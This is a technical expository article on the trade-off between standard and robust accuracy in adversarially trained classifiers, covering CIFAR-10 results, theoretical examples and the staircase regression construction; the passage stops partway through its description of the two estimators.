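# Why adversarial training can lower standard accuracy even when infinite data would allow both standard and robust accuracy

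## Standard accuracy, robust accuracy and what adversarial training does to them

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to keep giving the same answer when someone slightly alters its input. It grew out of work on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. Around 2013, researchers found that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make an otherwise accurate classifier give a confident wrong answer. They called these altered inputs adversarial examples. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) traces the remedy to Szegedy and colleagues, who trained networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. Most later work follows the version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017).

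An adversarially trained classifier resists alterations far better, but it often makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures, and researchers disagree about why. Some argue that robustness and accuracy are different goals. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, showed that standard accuracy can also fall in a problem where a single predictor is best for both, solely because the training set is finite.

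### Two kinds of error

Suppose that inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ come in pairs from a probability distribution $P$. A predictor $f_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, maps each input to an answer, and a loss $\ell$ measures how bad that answer is. In regression, where the answer is a number, the usual loss is the squared difference. In classification the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The standard error is the average loss on unaltered inputs:

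$$L_{\text{std}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big].$$

The robust error is the same average after an adversary has replaced each input by the worst member of its perturbation set $B(x)$, the collection of altered versions of $x$ on which the predictor ought to give the same answer:

$$L_{\text{rob}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y)\Big].$$

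With the 0–1 loss, standard accuracy and robust accuracy are one minus these two errors. Since $B(x)$ contains $x$ itself, the robust error is never smaller than the standard error. For classifiers, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) calls the difference the boundary error. It is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right when they are unaltered but wrong after some allowed alteration.

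For images the usual perturbation set is a small $\ell_\infty$ ball,

$$B(x) = \{x' : \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\},$$

where the norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. An adversary may thus change every pixel value at once, but none of them by more than $\varepsilon$. In experiments on small colour photographs $\varepsilon$ is typically 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, about three per cent of the range. Other sets contain small rotations of a picture, or sentences with some words replaced by synonyms. What matters for everything that follows is whether the alterations are label-preserving, meaning that they leave the distribution of the correct answer unchanged: $P(y \mid x') = P(y \mid x)$ for every $x'$ in $B(x)$. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, call such perturbations "consistent" and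 build their analysis on them.

### Learning from a sample

Nobody who trains a model has access to $P$. What they have is a sample, the training set of $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. Standard training minimises the average loss on that sample. Adversarial training minimises the average worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \; \max_{x'\in B(x_i)} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y_i).$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is training against that attack. Computing the maximum exactly is infeasible for a large neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent, which starts from a random point of $B(x)$, repeatedly moves every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the result back into $B(x)$ if it has left. They ran this procedure from 100,000 random starting points around individual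 images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that the procedure comes near the worst case, but it doesn't rule out an isolated worse point. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper estimate, since a stronger attack could only lower it. In small problems, where the maximum can be computed, the method is called robust training.

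A learner minimises the training error, which is an average over the sample, but the aim is a low error under $P$, which researchers estimate on a separate test set. Generalisation means that a low training error carries over to a low error under $P$. As $n$ grows, the sample average approaches the expectation under $P$, and in the idealised infinite-data limit the learner minimises that expectation directly. The Bayes-optimal predictor is the one with the lowest possible standard error under $P$. Even with unlimited data, a learner may be unable to reach it if the hypothesis class, the set of predictors from which the method may choose, is too restricted, as when a method limited to straight lines has to fit a curve.

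Modern networks have the opposite problem, because their hypothesis classes are so large that many predictors interpolate the data (fit every training point exactly) but can disagree widely elsewhere. Which one is learned depends on the method's inductive bias, its preference among predictors that fit the data equally well. For example, suppose a linear model has two parameters and the training set requires only $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 2$. Infinitely many settings fit, including $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(5,-3)$. The minimum-norm interpolant, the one with the smallest $\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2$, is $(1,1)$. If the true parameters are $(2,0)$, the preference for small norms gives the wrong predictor, even though it makes no error on the training data. Regularisation builds in a similar preference more gently by minimising the training loss plus a penalty such as $\lambda\|f\|^2$, where a larger $\lambda$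 puts more weight on simplicity and less on the fit.

Whether the learner finds the minimum depends partly on whether the loss is convex. A loss is convex in the parameters if, between any two settings, its graph never rises above the straight line that joins its values at those settings. If no small step from a point lowers a convex function, that point is a global minimum. The maximum of several convex functions is also convex, so a convex loss stays convex when we take its worst case over a perturbation set. Neural networks lack this guarantee because their training loss is not convex, and the attacker's inner problem has no such guarantee either.

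### The drop on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Raghunathan and colleagues opened their 2019 paper with the following figures for CIFAR-10.

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy, test images | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Robust accuracy, test images | 3.5% | 45.8% |
| Standard accuracy, training images | 100% | 100% |
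| Robust accuracy, training images | not reported | 100% |

The 95.2%, 87.3% and 45.8% match results that Mądry and colleagues had obtained with a wide residual network (a common type of image classifier) at $\varepsilon = 8$. The 3.5% is less certain, because in 2020 Raghunathan and colleagues reported 0.8% for a network with standard training, but at either accuracy the network has practically no defence. Later methods have raised both the standard and the robust test accuracy of robust models.

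In the table, adversarial training lowers standard test accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. The error rate rises from 4.8% to 12.7%, which means more than two and a half times as many misclassified photographs. Both networks classify every unperturbed training image correctly, so the gap appears only on new images. The adversarially trained network's robustness also generalises badly, with robust accuracy falling from 100% on the training images to 45.8% on the test images.

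This ought to be surprising, because if a slightly altered image of a cat still shows a cat, adversarial training gives the learner additional correct information about cats. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a popular view of adversarial training as the "ultimate" form of data augmentation, the routine practice of adding altered copies of training images to improve accuracy. On that view, the worst-case copies are the most instructive, so training on them should raise standard accuracy.

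### Four explanations

When adversarial training lowers standard accuracy, the cause may be a conflict between standard and robust accuracy, a hypothesis class that is too small, a failure of optimisation, or too small a sample.

Tsipras and colleagues argue that standard and robust accuracy can conflict, using a classification problem in which an accurate classifier has to pool many weak clues, each of which an adversary can reverse with a tiny change. In their main example, any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 99% has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, however much data it learned from. The usual objection is that people recognise photographs accurately and are not fooled by invisible changes, so a classifier that is good at both must exist for photographs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) supports this conclusion with measurements from CIFAR-10 and three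 other datasets. Apart from a handful of noisy examples, images of different classes lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so a boundary can separate them without any allowed perturbation crossing it. Tsipras and colleagues reply to the argument from human vision that people score lower than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models exploit brittle features that people ignore, and that a model would lose accuracy if it had to give those features up. The reply has some force, but it concerns the last few points of accuracy on a benchmark and gives no reason to think that imperceptible changes alter what a picture shows.

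Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, the hypothesis class may not contain it. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each of $n$ coordinates equals $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49. For large $n$, the sign of the sum is almost always right. But the sum is only about $0.02n$ away from zero, and an adversary who may move each coordinate by $\tfrac12$ can shift it by $\tfrac12 n$. Nakkiran proves that the robust error of every linear classifier stays above a fixed constant. Yet rounding each coordinate to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$ before adding them up undoes the attack, so the trade-off comes from the restriction to linear classifiers. In a second construction, the robust classifier needs exponentially more computation than one that is only accurate.

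Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) think this does not explain CIFAR-10, because a network that reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images looks expressive enough. But robustly fitting the training set does not prove that the model class contains a predictor with both high standard and high robust accuracy. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove that a network with roughly $Nd$ parameters can robustly fit $N$ well-separated training points in $d$ dimensions, whereas low robust error on new data can require a number of parameters exponential in $d$, even when the classes are linearly separable. Their lower bound shows that such hard distributions exist, but not whether photographs form one. It also concerns robust error, so it does not directly explain lost standard accuracy. Capacity does matter for small networks. When Mądry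 and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although standard training of the same networks gave accurate classifiers.

Optimisation could lower standard accuracy in two ways. First, training can stop before it reaches a good solution. Tsipras and colleagues had reported a trade-off on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but Raghunathan and colleagues traced it to adversarial training that had not converged. With a different choice of starting weights, they saw no drop in standard accuracy. Perfect training accuracy rules out this kind of failure on CIFAR-10. Second, because many settings of the weights reach 100% training accuracy, adversarial training could still lead gradient descent to one that generalises badly.

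The remaining possible explanation is that the training set is too small. The two goals may be compatible, the model class rich enough and the optimiser effective, but with only 50,000 photographs the adversarial objective selects a predictor with lower standard accuracy than the standard objective does. In that case, enough photographs would remove the gap.

How much data it takes to reach a high *robust* accuracy is a separate question. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies it with two overlapping Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, one for each class. A single training example is enough for a standard error of at most 1%. For perturbations of a fixed small size, a robust error that low takes on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples, and no learning algorithm can manage with fewer, up to a logarithmic factor. In both cases the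 successful classifier is built from a plain average of the examples, each multiplied by its label, so robustness requires more data in this problem but doesn't lower standard accuracy. The puzzle in the CIFAR-10 table is why an adversarially trained model has lower standard accuracy than a standardly trained model that had the same data.

Only a problem that rules out the other three explanations can show that a finite sample alone causes a loss of standard accuracy. Its perturbations must be label-preserving, so that the Bayes-optimal predictor is also the most robust one. The hypothesis class must contain that predictor. The loss must be convex and the worst case exactly computable, so that standard and robust training both reach their true minimum. If robust training on a small sample still produces the higher standard error, and the difference disappears as the sample grows, the finite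 sample must be the cause. The staircase problem, a one-dimensional regression that Raghunathan and colleagues designed for this purpose, meets these conditions. A constructed example can prove that the mechanism exists, but not that it explains a neural network's eight-point loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. The obvious test is whether that accuracy gap narrows as the number of training images increases.

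## When infinite data removes the conflict and when it does not

The staircase problem relies on a theorem that Raghunathan and colleagues prove in the appendix to their 2019 paper. If the Bayes-optimal predictor gives a single answer throughout each perturbation set, and the hypothesis class contains this predictor, then it has the lowest possible robust error and standard error, so adversarial training with unlimited data need not lower standard accuracy. If either condition fails, adversarial training can lower standard accuracy even with unlimited data. Most well-known examples of a trade-off between robustness and accuracy violate one of these two conditions.

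### A predictor that is best on both counts

The proof is simplest for regression with squared loss. Write $f^\star(x) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$ for the average correct answer at $x$. For any predictor $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-f^\star(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f^\star(x)-y)^2\big].$$

The cross term vanishes because the noise $y - f^\star(x)$ averages to zero at every $x$. The last term does not depend on $f$, and the one before it is zero when $f = f^\star$, so $f^\star$ is Bayes-optimal.

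Now suppose that $f^\star$ is constant on every perturbation set, meaning that $f^\star(\tilde x) = f^\star(x)$ for all $\tilde x \in B(x)$. The adversary may replace $x$ by $\tilde x$ but has to leave $y$ alone, so no choice of $\tilde x$ changes the loss of $f^\star$:

$$\max_{\tilde x \in B(x)} (f^\star(\tilde x)-y)^2 = (f^\star(x)-y)^2.$$

Taking the average over $P$ gives $L_{\text{rob}}(f^\star) = L_{\text{std}}(f^\star)$. Any other predictor $f$ has a robust error at least as large as its own standard error, because $B(x)$ contains $x$, and its standard error is at least as large as that of $f^\star$. Together,

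$$L_{\text{rob}}(f) \;\ge\; L_{\text{std}}(f) \;\ge\; L_{\text{std}}(f^\star) \;=\; L_{\text{rob}}(f^\star),$$

so no predictor has a lower robust error than $f^\star$.

Any predictor $\hat f$ that minimises the robust error satisfies $L_{\text{std}}(\hat f) \le L_{\text{rob}}(\hat f) = L_{\text{rob}}(f^\star) = L_{\text{std}}(f^\star)$, so it also has the lowest possible standard error. Adversarial training with infinite data and exact optimisation finds such a predictor, so it cannot raise the standard error.

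For classification with the 0–1 loss, the Bayes-optimal classifier picks the most probable label at each input, $f_c^\star(x) = \arg\max_y P(y \mid x)$, because answering $k$ at $x$ is wrong with probability $1 - P(k \mid x)$. The rest of the proof is unchanged, provided that the most probable label is the same throughout $B(x)$, even if the probabilities vary. For example, the theorem still holds if a perturbation lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.9 to 0.6, but it fails if the probability drops to 0.4 and "dog" takes the other 0.6. Similarly, for squared loss, only the conditional mean has to be constant throughout $B(x)$. Label-preserving perturbations satisfy both requirements.

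Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability the model gives to the correct label. The best predictor for this loss is the full list of probabilities $P(y \mid x)$. The same argument then requires each of these probabilities to stay constant, so it no longer holds if one falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

### What does not follow from the proof

The theorem compares two minima under the true distribution. It does not establish how quickly a learner approaches either one, so robust training might need a thousand times as many examples as standard training to reach the same predictor. Proving that the learner converges at all requires further assumptions, namely that sample averages approach their expectations uniformly over the predictor class and that any regularisation penalty becomes negligible relative to the loss on the data as $n$ grows.

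The standard and robust objectives also do not always have the same set of minimisers. Every minimiser of the robust error also minimises the standard error, but the reverse can fail if perturbed inputs never occur in the data. Suppose that $x$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, that $y = x$, and that the adversary may add 0.1 to the input. The standard error depends only on $f(0)$ and $f(1)$. A predictor with $f(0)=0$, $f(1)=f(1.1)=1$ and $f(0.1)=50$ has a standard error of zero and a robust error of 1,250. In standard training, no amount of data from this distribution would correct the value at 0.1, and only a helpful inductive bias could. Raghunathan and colleagues avoid this difficulty in the staircase problem by giving every perturbed input a positive probability.

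Photographs are probably closer to the two-point example, because cameras rarely produce the patterns that an attack adds to an image. If so, a network with standard training could remain vulnerable to attack after seeing unlimited photographs, even though a robust network with the same standard accuracy exists.

### Alterations that change the best answer

In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the conflict remains however large the hypothesis class is, because the Bayes-optimal classifier's prediction can change within a perturbation set. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p = 0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, and each is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

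With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.04$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.6% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, and its mean is four standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.997% of the time. An adversary who can change every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.08$ can shift the mean of every weak feature from $0.04y$ to $-0.04y$, after which the sign of the average is right only 0.003% of the time. The same change is far too small to reverse $x_1$, which is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a classifier that uses only $x_1$ has an accuracy of 95% with or without the attack.

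Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$, which is $19\delta$ here. The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose strong feature points one way and whose weak features, taken together, point the other way. In unaltered data, this disagreement almost always means that the strong feature is wrong, which happens 5% of the time, whereas under the attack it almost always means that the strong feature is right, which happens 95% of the time. The classifier cannot tell the two situations apart. If it follows the strong feature whenever there is a disagreement, it gains 95 points of robust accuracy and loses 5 points of standard accuracy. Following the strong feature in only some of these cases changes the two accuracies in the same ratio. A classifier with 96% standard accuracy can therefore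 have at most 76% robust accuracy.

These alterations are small, but they can change the most likely label. Suppose the true label is $+1$, the strong feature is $+1$, and the attack has pushed the average of the weak features to $-0.04$. By Bayes' rule, an unaltered input with these values would have odds of about four trillion to one in favour of the label $-1$, so the Bayes-optimal classifier predicts $-1$.

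Tsipras and colleagues compare two linear classifiers in the infinite-data limit. The one that minimises the ordinary loss has a standard accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. The one that minimises the worst-case loss has 95% standard and robust accuracy. More data therefore cannot close the gap of more than four percentage points in standard accuracy between them.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* gives a simpler example. The inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, which is divided into stretches of length $\varepsilon$ with alternating labels. The Bayes-optimal classifier follows the alternation and has a standard error of 0. But an adversary who can move any input by $\varepsilon$ can always reach a stretch with the opposite label, so the classifier's robust error is 1. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a standard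 error and a robust error of ½, and no classifier has a lower robust error. Raghunathan and colleagues note that the perturbation sets in this example overlap, so a predictor that is constant on each set must be constant everywhere. In the staircase problem the perturbation sets are disjoint, so a predictor can be robust and still give different outputs for different sets.

The same paper introduced TRADES, a widely used alternative to ordinary adversarial training. TRADES minimizes the loss on unaltered inputs plus a penalty for predictions that change within the perturbation set. In this problem, it produces the alternating classifier when the penalty's weight is very small and the constant classifier when the weight is very large.

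Whether a trade-off can survive unlimited data and computing power is also the question of Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*. They find that it can in three families of problems. Their adversary shifts the distribution of test inputs as a whole, subject to a limit $\varepsilon$ on the root-mean-square distance that the inputs travel, so it may move some inputs a long way and leave others where they are. For linear regression, with predictions $x^{\mathsf T}\theta$, they derive an exact formula for the robust error:

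$$L_{\text{rob}}(\theta) = \Big(\sqrt{L_{\text{std}}(\theta)} + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_2\Big)^2.$$

A one-dimensional example illustrates the formula. Let $y = 2x$ plus noise of variance 1, let $x$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The true slope, $\theta = 2$, has a standard error of 1 and a robust error of $(1+1)^2 = 4$. The slope with the lowest robust error is about 1.42, which lowers the robust error to 3.48 but raises the standard error to 1.33. The hypothesis class already contains the true function, so a richer class would not help. The conflict arises because $2x$ changes whenever $x$ does, while the robust loss compares the prediction at the perturbed input with the original input's label. A smaller slope reduces this mismatch because the prediction changes less when the input is perturbed.

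In their classification problem, Mehrabi and colleagues consider linear classifiers for two overlapping Gaussian clouds, and whether there is a trade-off depends on how the adversary's distance is measured. With Euclidean distance, there is none. If the clouds are round and the perturbations have a fixed size, for example, the adversary can push every input straight towards the boundary by the same distance $\varepsilon$, whichever way the boundary faces, so the boundary that is best for unaltered inputs is also best for altered ones. This holds even though the Bayes-optimal classifier is not constant on perturbation sets that straddle the boundary, so the conditions of Raghunathan and colleagues' theorem are sufficient for a shared optimum but not necessary. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary, however, does more damage to a classifier that spreads its weight over many coordinates, which shifts the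 robust optimum towards a few strong coordinates, much as in Tsipras and colleagues' example.

The third family consists of two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. Mehrabi and colleagues also find a trade-off here and study how it varies with the network's width, but they use an approximation of the robust error that is accurate only for small $\varepsilon$.

### Hypothesis classes that are too small

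In Nakkiran's main example, each coordinate matches the label with probability 0.51 and the adversary may move it by up to ½. A classifier that rounds each coordinate before adding gives the same prediction throughout each perturbation set, but the hypothesis class contains only linear classifiers, which cannot round. For any weights $w$, the average evidence for the correct label is at most $0.02\,\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the attack removes $0.5\,\|w\|_1$.

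Within this restricted class, classifiers with higher standard accuracy have lower robust accuracy. A classifier that uses one coordinate is right 51% of the time, and the attack does not affect it, since a shift of ½ cannot reverse the sign of $+1$ or $-1$. A classifier that adds up 10,000 coordinates is right about 97.7% of the time on unaltered inputs and almost never under attack. Nakkiran proves that for any classifier that adds up some subset of the coordinates, the robust error plus a fixed power of the standard error is at least 1. An experimenter who tried only such classifiers would see a smooth trade-off at every sample size and might well conclude that the task itself caused it.

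Nakkiran's second construction shows that simple preprocessing, such as rounding, cannot always make a standard classifier robust. The input consists of a string of bits $z$ and one extra number, which is $\varepsilon$ or 0 depending on the label. The label is $g(z)$, where $g$ takes exponential time to compute. A standard classifier can read the label off the extra number. An adversary who may change each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ can erase that number, leaving no way to find the label except to compute $g$. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but every classifier that runs in a reasonable time has a robust error close to ½. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature and suggests a more realistic version, in which $g$ is merely too hard for networks of a given size to compute.

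### Whether photographs meet the conditions

Nakkiran relies on the argument that people are robust and accurate classifiers of photographs. In the conference version of their paper, Tsipras and colleagues object that there is "no concrete evidence" that people are perfect classifiers of this kind.

The objection is correct, but the argument is still useful if people make some errors. Suppose that people label a share $h$ of the images correctly even after the worst allowed alteration. Then the most robust classifier has a robust accuracy of at least $h$, so its standard accuracy is also at least $h$. A conflict between the two goals can therefore lower standard accuracy by at most the difference between the best achievable standard accuracy and $h$. If adversarial training still reached only 87.3% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 with unlimited data, a sufficiently rich class of classifiers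 and perfect optimisation, then people could label no more than 87.3% of the perturbed images correctly. Experiments can measure how many they do label correctly.

Human vision is weaker evidence for the exact condition in the theorem. That condition concerns the label an input usually has when it occurs in the data, not the label it had before someone altered it. An altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but the altered inputs in Tsipras and colleagues' problem also keep their original labels, and the Bayes-optimal classifier misclassifies them. The same would happen with photographs if they contain brittle but informative features, as Tsipras and colleagues suspect.

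A conflict like the one between alternating intervals arises only if inputs with different labels lie close together. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measures how close they are in image datasets. The table gives the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distances between images of different classes, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual $\varepsilon$ | Smallest distance, two training images | Smallest distance, test image to training image |
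|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figure for SVHN leaves out three of its 73,257 training images, two of them copies of one picture with conflicting labels, and Restricted ImageNet has a few similar problems. Every distance in the table exceeds $2\varepsilon$. If the same holds for all images that the distribution can produce, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible image is both robust and perfectly accurate. When an image is at least $2r$ from every other class, changing it by less than $r$ leaves it closer to its own class than to any other.

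The conclusion depends entirely on that "if", as the paper partly acknowledges. A finite sample can look well separated even when the underlying classes overlap, especially in high dimensions, and this happens in Tsipras and colleagues' own problem. With 10,000 weak features of variance 1, two examples from different classes differ by more than 4 in at least one feature so reliably that one would not expect an exception even among billions of pairs. Because $2\varepsilon$ is only 0.16 here, samples would look even better separated than CIFAR-10 does, yet every highly accurate classifier is fragile.

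The paper replies to Tsipras and colleagues that their bound requires $\varepsilon$ to be as large as the distance between the class means of the weak features, whereas attacks on images are small compared with the distance between classes. But these are different distances. In the example above, the class means of a weak feature are 0.08 apart, while individual examples are more than 4 apart. The measurements show that the benchmarks contain hardly any pairs of the kind that cause trouble in the interval problem, but they don't show whether photographs contain many weak, reversible clues.

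The second condition is that the hypothesis class contains a suitable predictor. Raghunathan and colleagues infer this from the 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but the table gives another reason to doubt that inference. Training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, so a rule that copies the label of the nearest training image has 100% robust training accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.031$, even if it does badly on new images.

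A class that contains no robust classifier can even fit a training set robustly. Nakkiran's linear classifiers can do this when the training set has two examples. Multiplying each example by its label gives two vectors. The classifier puts weight only on the coordinates where these vectors agree, and each weight has the sign they share. The margin on both training examples is then the full $\|w\|_1$. The attack removes half of it, so the classifier still gets both right. On new inputs it is as fragile as every other linear classifier for this problem.

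Perfect robust training accuracy shows that a network has enough capacity to fit the training images robustly. Ruling out a lack of capacity more fully would require a network that is robust on new images and as accurate on them as a standardly trained one.

### How far robust training moves an unrestricted boundary

In many classification problems the classes overlap, and the most probable label changes as one crosses a boundary. The Bayes-optimal classifier is then constant on most perturbation sets but not on those that straddle the boundary. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, worked out how much this matters when there are two classes and the learner may choose any classifier whatsoever. Let $A_0$ be the region in which the Bayes-optimal classifier answers 1, and let $A_\varepsilon$ be the corresponding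 region for a classifier with the lowest possible robust error. They prove that, inside any bounded part of the input space, the distance between the two regions is

- at most a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if the boundary of $A_0$ may have corners, provided that they are not infinitely sharp;
- at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the boundary is smooth.

The distance here is the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any point of either region lies from the other. The theorem also requires the difference between the two class densities to grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary of $A_0$, so that one label is clearly more likely as soon as one moves away from the boundary.

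The two rates come from comparing how much error is removed and how much is added when the classifier's boundary changes. Suppose that $A_\varepsilon$ extends a distance $D$ beyond $A_0$, into a region where the label 0 is more probable. Removing a ball of radius $r$ from the protruding part lowers the error per unit of volume by an amount proportional to $D$, because the classifier now gives the more probable label there. It also creates new boundary that an adversary can exploit, which raises the error per unit of volume by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon/r$. Near a corner the ball has to be small, with a radius of about $D/2$. Removing it therefore lowers the total error whenever $D$ is much larger than $\varepsilon/D$, so the most robust classifier cannot have a $D$ much larger than $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Along a smooth boundary the ball can have a fixed radius, and the same reasoning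 limits $D$ to the order of $\varepsilon$.

This result concerns only the position of the boundary. The loss of standard accuracy depends on how many inputs fall between the two boundaries and how strongly the data there favour one label. Close to the Bayes-optimal boundary, both labels are nearly equally probable, so choosing the less likely label there adds little standard error. If the boundary moves by at most $\delta$ and the densities vary smoothly, the extra standard error within a bounded region is at most of order $\delta^2$. However, the constants depend on the distribution and typically grow with the dimension, so the bound can be too loose to guarantee anything for a particular problem and $\varepsilon$.

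The theorem therefore does not contradict Tsipras and colleagues. The bound of $19\delta$ in their example applies to every classifier, so a richer class would not remove the conflict, although Morris and colleagues describe it as one among linear classifiers. A weaker adversary does remove it. If the adversary can change the features by only 0.01 instead of 0.08, the average of the weak features stays three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and a classifier that uses this average has a robust accuracy of about 99.9%.

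Morris and colleagues also prove that the same bounds hold with high probability when the learner labels a finite sample of $n$ points so as to minimise the worst-case training error, provided $n$ is large enough. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ bound requires $n$ to be of order $\varepsilon^{-3d/2}$ in $d$ dimensions, and the bound for smooth boundaries requires slightly more than $\varepsilon^{-2d}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and ten dimensions, the first requires about $10^{15}$ examples and the second more than $10^{20}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and at $\varepsilon = 0.031$ the smaller requirement has nearly seven thousand digits. These sample sizes are sufficient but may be far from necessary, since the proof must cover cases where the data fill the whole space and both labels occur everywhere in it. Even so, a guarantee that requires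 this many examples doesn't help predict the results of adversarial training on 50,000 photographs.

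## A convex problem in which robust training does worse on small samples

A guarantee that requires $10^{15}$ examples does not apply to robust training on forty, so Raghunathan and colleagues designed a problem with a single input variable, small enough for a computer to find the exact best fit under either training objective. A simple function fits nearly all the data in this problem, but only a complicated function can also fit the rare perturbed inputs. A small sample rarely includes those inputs, so standard training on it usually produces the simple function. Robust training must fit them even when there is too little data to determine the complicated function everywhere.

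### The staircase

The inputs cluster around the integers $0, 1, \dots, s-1$, which serve as anchor points. To generate an input, one first draws an anchor $i$. With probability $1-\delta$ the input is $i$ itself, and with probability $\delta/2$ each it is $i-\varepsilon$ or $i+\varepsilon$. Here $\delta$ is small and $\varepsilon$ is below ½, so rounding an input always recovers its anchor. The correct answer is

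$$y = m\lfloor x\rceil + \sigma v,$$

where $\lfloor x\rceil$ is the integer nearest to $x$, $m$ is a slope, and $v$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution. With $m=1$ the true function $f^\star(x)=\lfloor x\rceil$ is a staircase, level around each integer with a step up between one integer and the next. At the anchors alone, it has exactly the same values as the straight line $y=x$.

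The perturbation set of an input contains its anchor and the two points beside it:

$$B(x) = \{\lfloor x\rceil-\varepsilon,\ \lfloor x\rceil,\ \lfloor x\rceil+\varepsilon\}.$$

All three points have the same distribution of correct answers, so the perturbations are label-preserving. The staircase is constant on every perturbation set, and by the shared-optimum theorem of the previous section, it minimizes both standard and robust error.

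The first five anchors have a weight of 0.2 each and all later ones 0.01 each, which are then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With ten stairs, each of the lower five has a probability of 19% and each of the upper five just under 1%. Raghunathan and colleagues say they chose these weights to "exaggerate the difference" between the two methods on small samples.

The learner chooses among cubic splines, which are curves made of cubic polynomials that join smoothly at fixed points called knots. There is a knot at each of the $3s$ possible inputs, so a spline can take any values there, including those of the staircase. Every spline in the class has the form $f_\theta(x)=\Phi(x)^{\mathsf T}\theta$, where $\Phi(x)$ lists the heights of $3s+2$ fixed basis curves at $x$. The curve bends, but its height at any given input is linear in the parameters $\theta$. The penalty measures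 how much it bends:

$$\|f\|^2 = \int f''(t)^2\,dt = \theta^{\mathsf T}\Omega\,\theta.$$

The inductive bias favours straight lines over staircases, because a line has zero second derivative and so incurs no penalty, whereas a staircase bends twice at every step.

### Two estimators and an exact solution

Given $n$ training pairs, the standard and robust estimators are

$$\hat f^{\text{std}} = \arg\min_f \sum_{i=1}^n (f(x_i)-y_i)^2 + \lambda\|f\|^2,$$

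$$\hat f^{\text{rob}} = \arg\min_f \sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\tilde x\in B(x_i)} (f(\tilde x)-y_i)^2 + \lambda\|f\|^2.$$

The first has a closed-form solution, $\hat\theta_{\text{std}} = (\Phi^{\mathsf T}\Phi+\lambda\Omega)^{-1}\Phi^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{y}$, where the rows of the matrix $\Phi$ are the vectors $\Phi(x_i)$. The second has no such formula because of the maximum, but it is still convex.

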